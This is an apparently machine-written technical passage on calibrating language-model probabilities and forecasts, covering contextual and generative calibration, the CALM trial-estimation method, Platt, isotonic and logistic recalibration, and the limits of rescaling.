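Some corrections don't need known outcomes, because they are based on an estimate of how far the prompt itself pushes the model towards an answer. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues developed one for GPT-3 in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), after finding two biases in its answers to prompts with solved examples. The model favored the answer that occurred most often in the examples, which is called majority-label bias. When the 2.7-billion-parameter version answered factual questions after four examples, 50% of its answers repeated an example's answer, although only 25% should have. The model also favored answers near the end of the prompt, which is called recency bias. After three positive film reviews followed by one negative, the same version called nearly 90% of new reviews negative.

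Their method, contextual calibration, replaces the case in question with a content-free input such as "N/A" and keeps the examples. With one pair of reviews, one positive and one negative, GPT-3 rated "N/A" as 61.8% positive. The correction divides the probability of each answer by its probability for "N/A" and rescales the results to add up to 1. A review that the model rates 70% positive then gets

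$$\frac{0.70/0.618}{0.70/0.618 + 0.30/0.382} = 0.59$$

With two possible answers, contextual calibration is a logistic correction with a slope of 1 and an intercept calculated from the model's probabilities for the input "N/A" instead of from resolved cases. With four examples in the prompt, it raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy in classifying news topics from 61% to 86%, but its accuracy on film reviews only from 93.6% to 94.3%.

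*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) objects that nobody had verified that "N/A" is neutral for a language model. Its method has the model write 100 new inputs in the style of the examples, classifies them with the same prompt, and averages the probabilities. This average is the base rate that the prompt implies, and the method corrects the model's predictions by dividing their probabilities by it. Across 12 tasks and 12 models, the method improved the F1 score by up to 27 points over uncorrected answers and by up to 9 over earlier corrections.

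The same study shows why such a simple correction can work. When GPT2-XL classified film reviews, the examples in the prompt shifted its base rate without much changing how it ranked the reviews. The AUROC typically exceeded 0.95 whichever examples the prompt contained, while the F1 score hardly reached 0.8.

Later methods are mostly attempts to estimate the bias more accurately. According to the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), one uses random words from the task's own texts instead of "N/A". Another, batch calibration, was developed to address both inaccurate bias estimates in tasks with several sentences and overfitting in a third method.

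These methods usually assume that all answers are equally common, which is a poor assumption for forecasting because most questions may resolve No. Someone who knows the real base rate can use it instead. If a prompt implies that 55% of events happen but the true share is 35%, multiplying the odds of each forecast by $\frac{0.35/0.65}{0.55/0.45} = 0.44$ turns 70% into 51%. This corrects a general tilt towards Yes or No but not forecasts that are too extreme in both directions. Effect sizes have no neutral answer, because nobody knows the right percentage to forecast for a placeholder such as a reminder scheme called "N/A".

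### Averaging over example sets in a trial

*Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* combines both uses of known outcomes in a method called CALM, first published in October 2025. CALM uses a model's predictions to make the estimate from a finished trial more precise, not to forecast a trial before it runs.

1. The researchers split the participants at random into three groups. The first supplies examples, the second the data for the correction, and the third the estimate. The groups later swap roles.
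2. To predict how a person would do under a treatment, the researchers draw a small set of examples from people who received it. They repeat this with many random sets and average the predictions, so that no single selection or order has much influence.
3. They subtract the average prediction for people with similar recorded characteristics, which removes any error common to all of them.
4. They multiply the remainder by a weight, the covariance of predictions and outcomes divided by the variance of the predictions. This is the slope of the linear correction, estimated separately for different kinds of people, and it is zero where the predictions are uninformative.

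To estimate the average outcome under treatment in a trial that treats half its participants, the last step adds these values for untreated people and subtracts them for treated people. If the untreated group happens to contain more people with good prospects, the estimate rises to compensate. Because assignment was random, the added and subtracted values cancel out on average, even if the model is badly biased. A poor model therefore makes the method less useful but doesn't distort the result in large samples.

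The simulations used an artificial population of 20,000 people, modelled on a study of smartphone apps for depression. GPT-4o-mini predicted the severity of each person's depression, with 200 random example sets per prediction. The table shows how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true effect, over 300 simulated trials with 400 or 2,000 participants. The comparison method used the same kind of predictions as an ordinary background variable:

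| Examples per prompt | CALM, 400 people | CALM, 2,000 people | Background variable, 400 people | Background variable, 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 96% | 96% | 94% |
| 6 | 94% | 95% | 92% | 93% |
| 10 | 96% | 95% | 90% | 92% |
| 14 | 95% | 94% | 89% | 92% |

With 300 trials, a deviation of one or two points can be chance, but 89% is clearly too low. The problem appeared only when the prompt included examples, probably because the same participants supplied both the examples and the estimate. Under CALM, more examples made the estimates more precise, and 14 examples gave the smallest spread.

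Four prompt styles, including one that splits the assessment into three steps, gave similar estimates on the real trial data. This would be expected if the prompts differ mainly in scale, since the weights compensate for such differences.

Averaging over 200 example sets for 2,000 participants takes at least 400,000 requests per treatment. It also can't make up for an unrepresentative pool of examples, which requires correcting the forecasts against cases similar to those being predicted.

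### Recalibration compared with prompting

The best evidence on forecasting questions comes from Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*. Their system, built on OpenAI's o3, searches the news and averages ten forecasts per question. They found the forecasts too cautious, with events that deserved 85% often getting 60%, and simple changes to the prompt were "largely ineffective" against this. Corrections to the finished number did help. On 498 ForecastBench questions, the average of ten forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140, and the corrections changed it as follows:

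| Correction | Slope fixed at √3 | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

The scores in the middle column come from corrections fitted without the question they were scored on. Fitted this way, the logistic correction lost about half of its gain, and isotonic regression lost nearly all of its gain. The slope of √3 came from earlier theoretical work and needed no fitting.

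These results conflict with those of Schoenegger and colleagues, whose boldest prompts did worst. The models and procedures differ. The average of several forecasts tends to be too moderate because each forecast reflects only part of the available evidence.

*Influences on LLM Calibration* (2025) crosses prompts with Platt scaling, though for a model's confidence in its own answers rather than for forecasts. One set of results shows the difference between the two approaches well:

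| Prompt | Calibration error | After Platt scaling | AUROC | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.447 | 0.276 | 0.713 | 0.713 |
| Chain of thought | 0.395 | 0.226 | 0.671 | 0.672 |
| Few-shot | 0.235 | 0.133 | 0.584 | 0.584 |

The examples reduced the calibration error more than Platt scaling did, but they made confidence much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (measured by AUROC), which Platt scaling did not. Part of the drop in AUROC may occur because the prompts also change which questions the model answers correctly. Using both methods gave the lowest calibration error, so a user with enough solved cases can combine them. The cases in the prompt must then be different from those used to fit the Platt scaling, or the model can copy the outcomes it is supposed to predict.

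### When a correction needs refitting

A correction is specific to one model, one prompt and one kind of question. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (November 2026), Yuan, Alur and colleagues took the same slope of √3 that had helped one system a year earlier and applied it to that system's successor, a forecaster based on GPT-5.1. The correction worsened the successor's Brier score on newer ForecastBench questions from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

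*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reports that forecasts tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions but underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. A single slope and intercept can't correct both biases, and will fit badly if the share of questions from each source changes. The paper's system therefore adds a separate intercept for each source, with a penalty that keeps it small. These intercepts preserve the order of forecasts within a source but can change the order between sources.

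Fitting a separate correction for each group of questions takes more data than fitting one overall correction. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), which recalibrates probabilities from outside sources, averages each group's own fit with the overall fit. The group's own fit gets a weight of $n/(n+50)$, where $n$ is the number of resolved questions in the group, so the two fits count equally when a group has 50 questions.

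The number of cases needed depends on the method. Suppose a model's forecasts are already correct, half of them 20% and half 80%. The true slope is 1, but a slope fitted to 50 questions has a standard error of about 0.26, so it could easily be 0.75 or 1.25, which would turn 80% into 74% or 85%. With 400 questions, the standard error is 0.09. For mathematics questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found large improvements with 50 solved cases, but two of the datasets needed more for stable results. Isotonic regression generally needs more cases than Platt scaling. With the 4,974 questions in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, the two were practically equal, at 0.0756 and 0.0757.

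A correction, like a chosen prompt, needs to be tested on questions that weren't used to fit it. If the data contain several forecasts of the same event made on different dates, all of them must go into either the fitting data or the test data. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* left out only one forecast at a time in its historical test and warns that the results may be too optimistic for this reason.

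### What rescaling can't repair

Correcting the scale helps more when a model's errors lie in the scale of its forecasts than when they lie in their order. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) fitted Platt scaling to seven models. Brier scores fell by 0.077 to 0.102 for the four models without special training, but by only 0.001 to 0.007 for the three with it. Most of the untrained models' disadvantage therefore came from scale. Some of it remained after correction, when Claude Opus 5 scored 0.200, compared with 0.171 for the best trained model.

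Confidence scores can have a low calibration error after correction and still not separate right answers from wrong ones well. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), Platt scaling and a related method often cut the calibration error from above 0.4 to below 0.03, but Brier scores stayed high. The corrected confidence matched the average accuracy but was still a poor guide to which answers were right.

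Methods that add information can improve forecasts more than rescaling alone. *CHAIN* (2026), which gives the model structured evidence about causes and timing, had a Brier score 0.036 lower than temperature scaling, the best of six corrections to direct forecasts. Its accuracy was also 8 percentage points higher. Temperature scaling cannot improve accuracy because it never moves a forecast across 50%. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), a small model trained on outcomes and human forecasts improved Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125. AUROC also rose from 0.723 to 0.742, so the small model changed the order of the forecasts as well as their scale.

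The written reasoning can supply some of the missing information. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5.1 forecast each question together with related ones, such as its opposite, and trained a small model to revise the forecasts after reading the reasoning behind them. This improved the Brier score by 9.3%, compared with 6.6% for averaging ten runs, although that difference could be due to chance. When the small model was given only the questions and the probabilities, the improvement fell to 2.7%.
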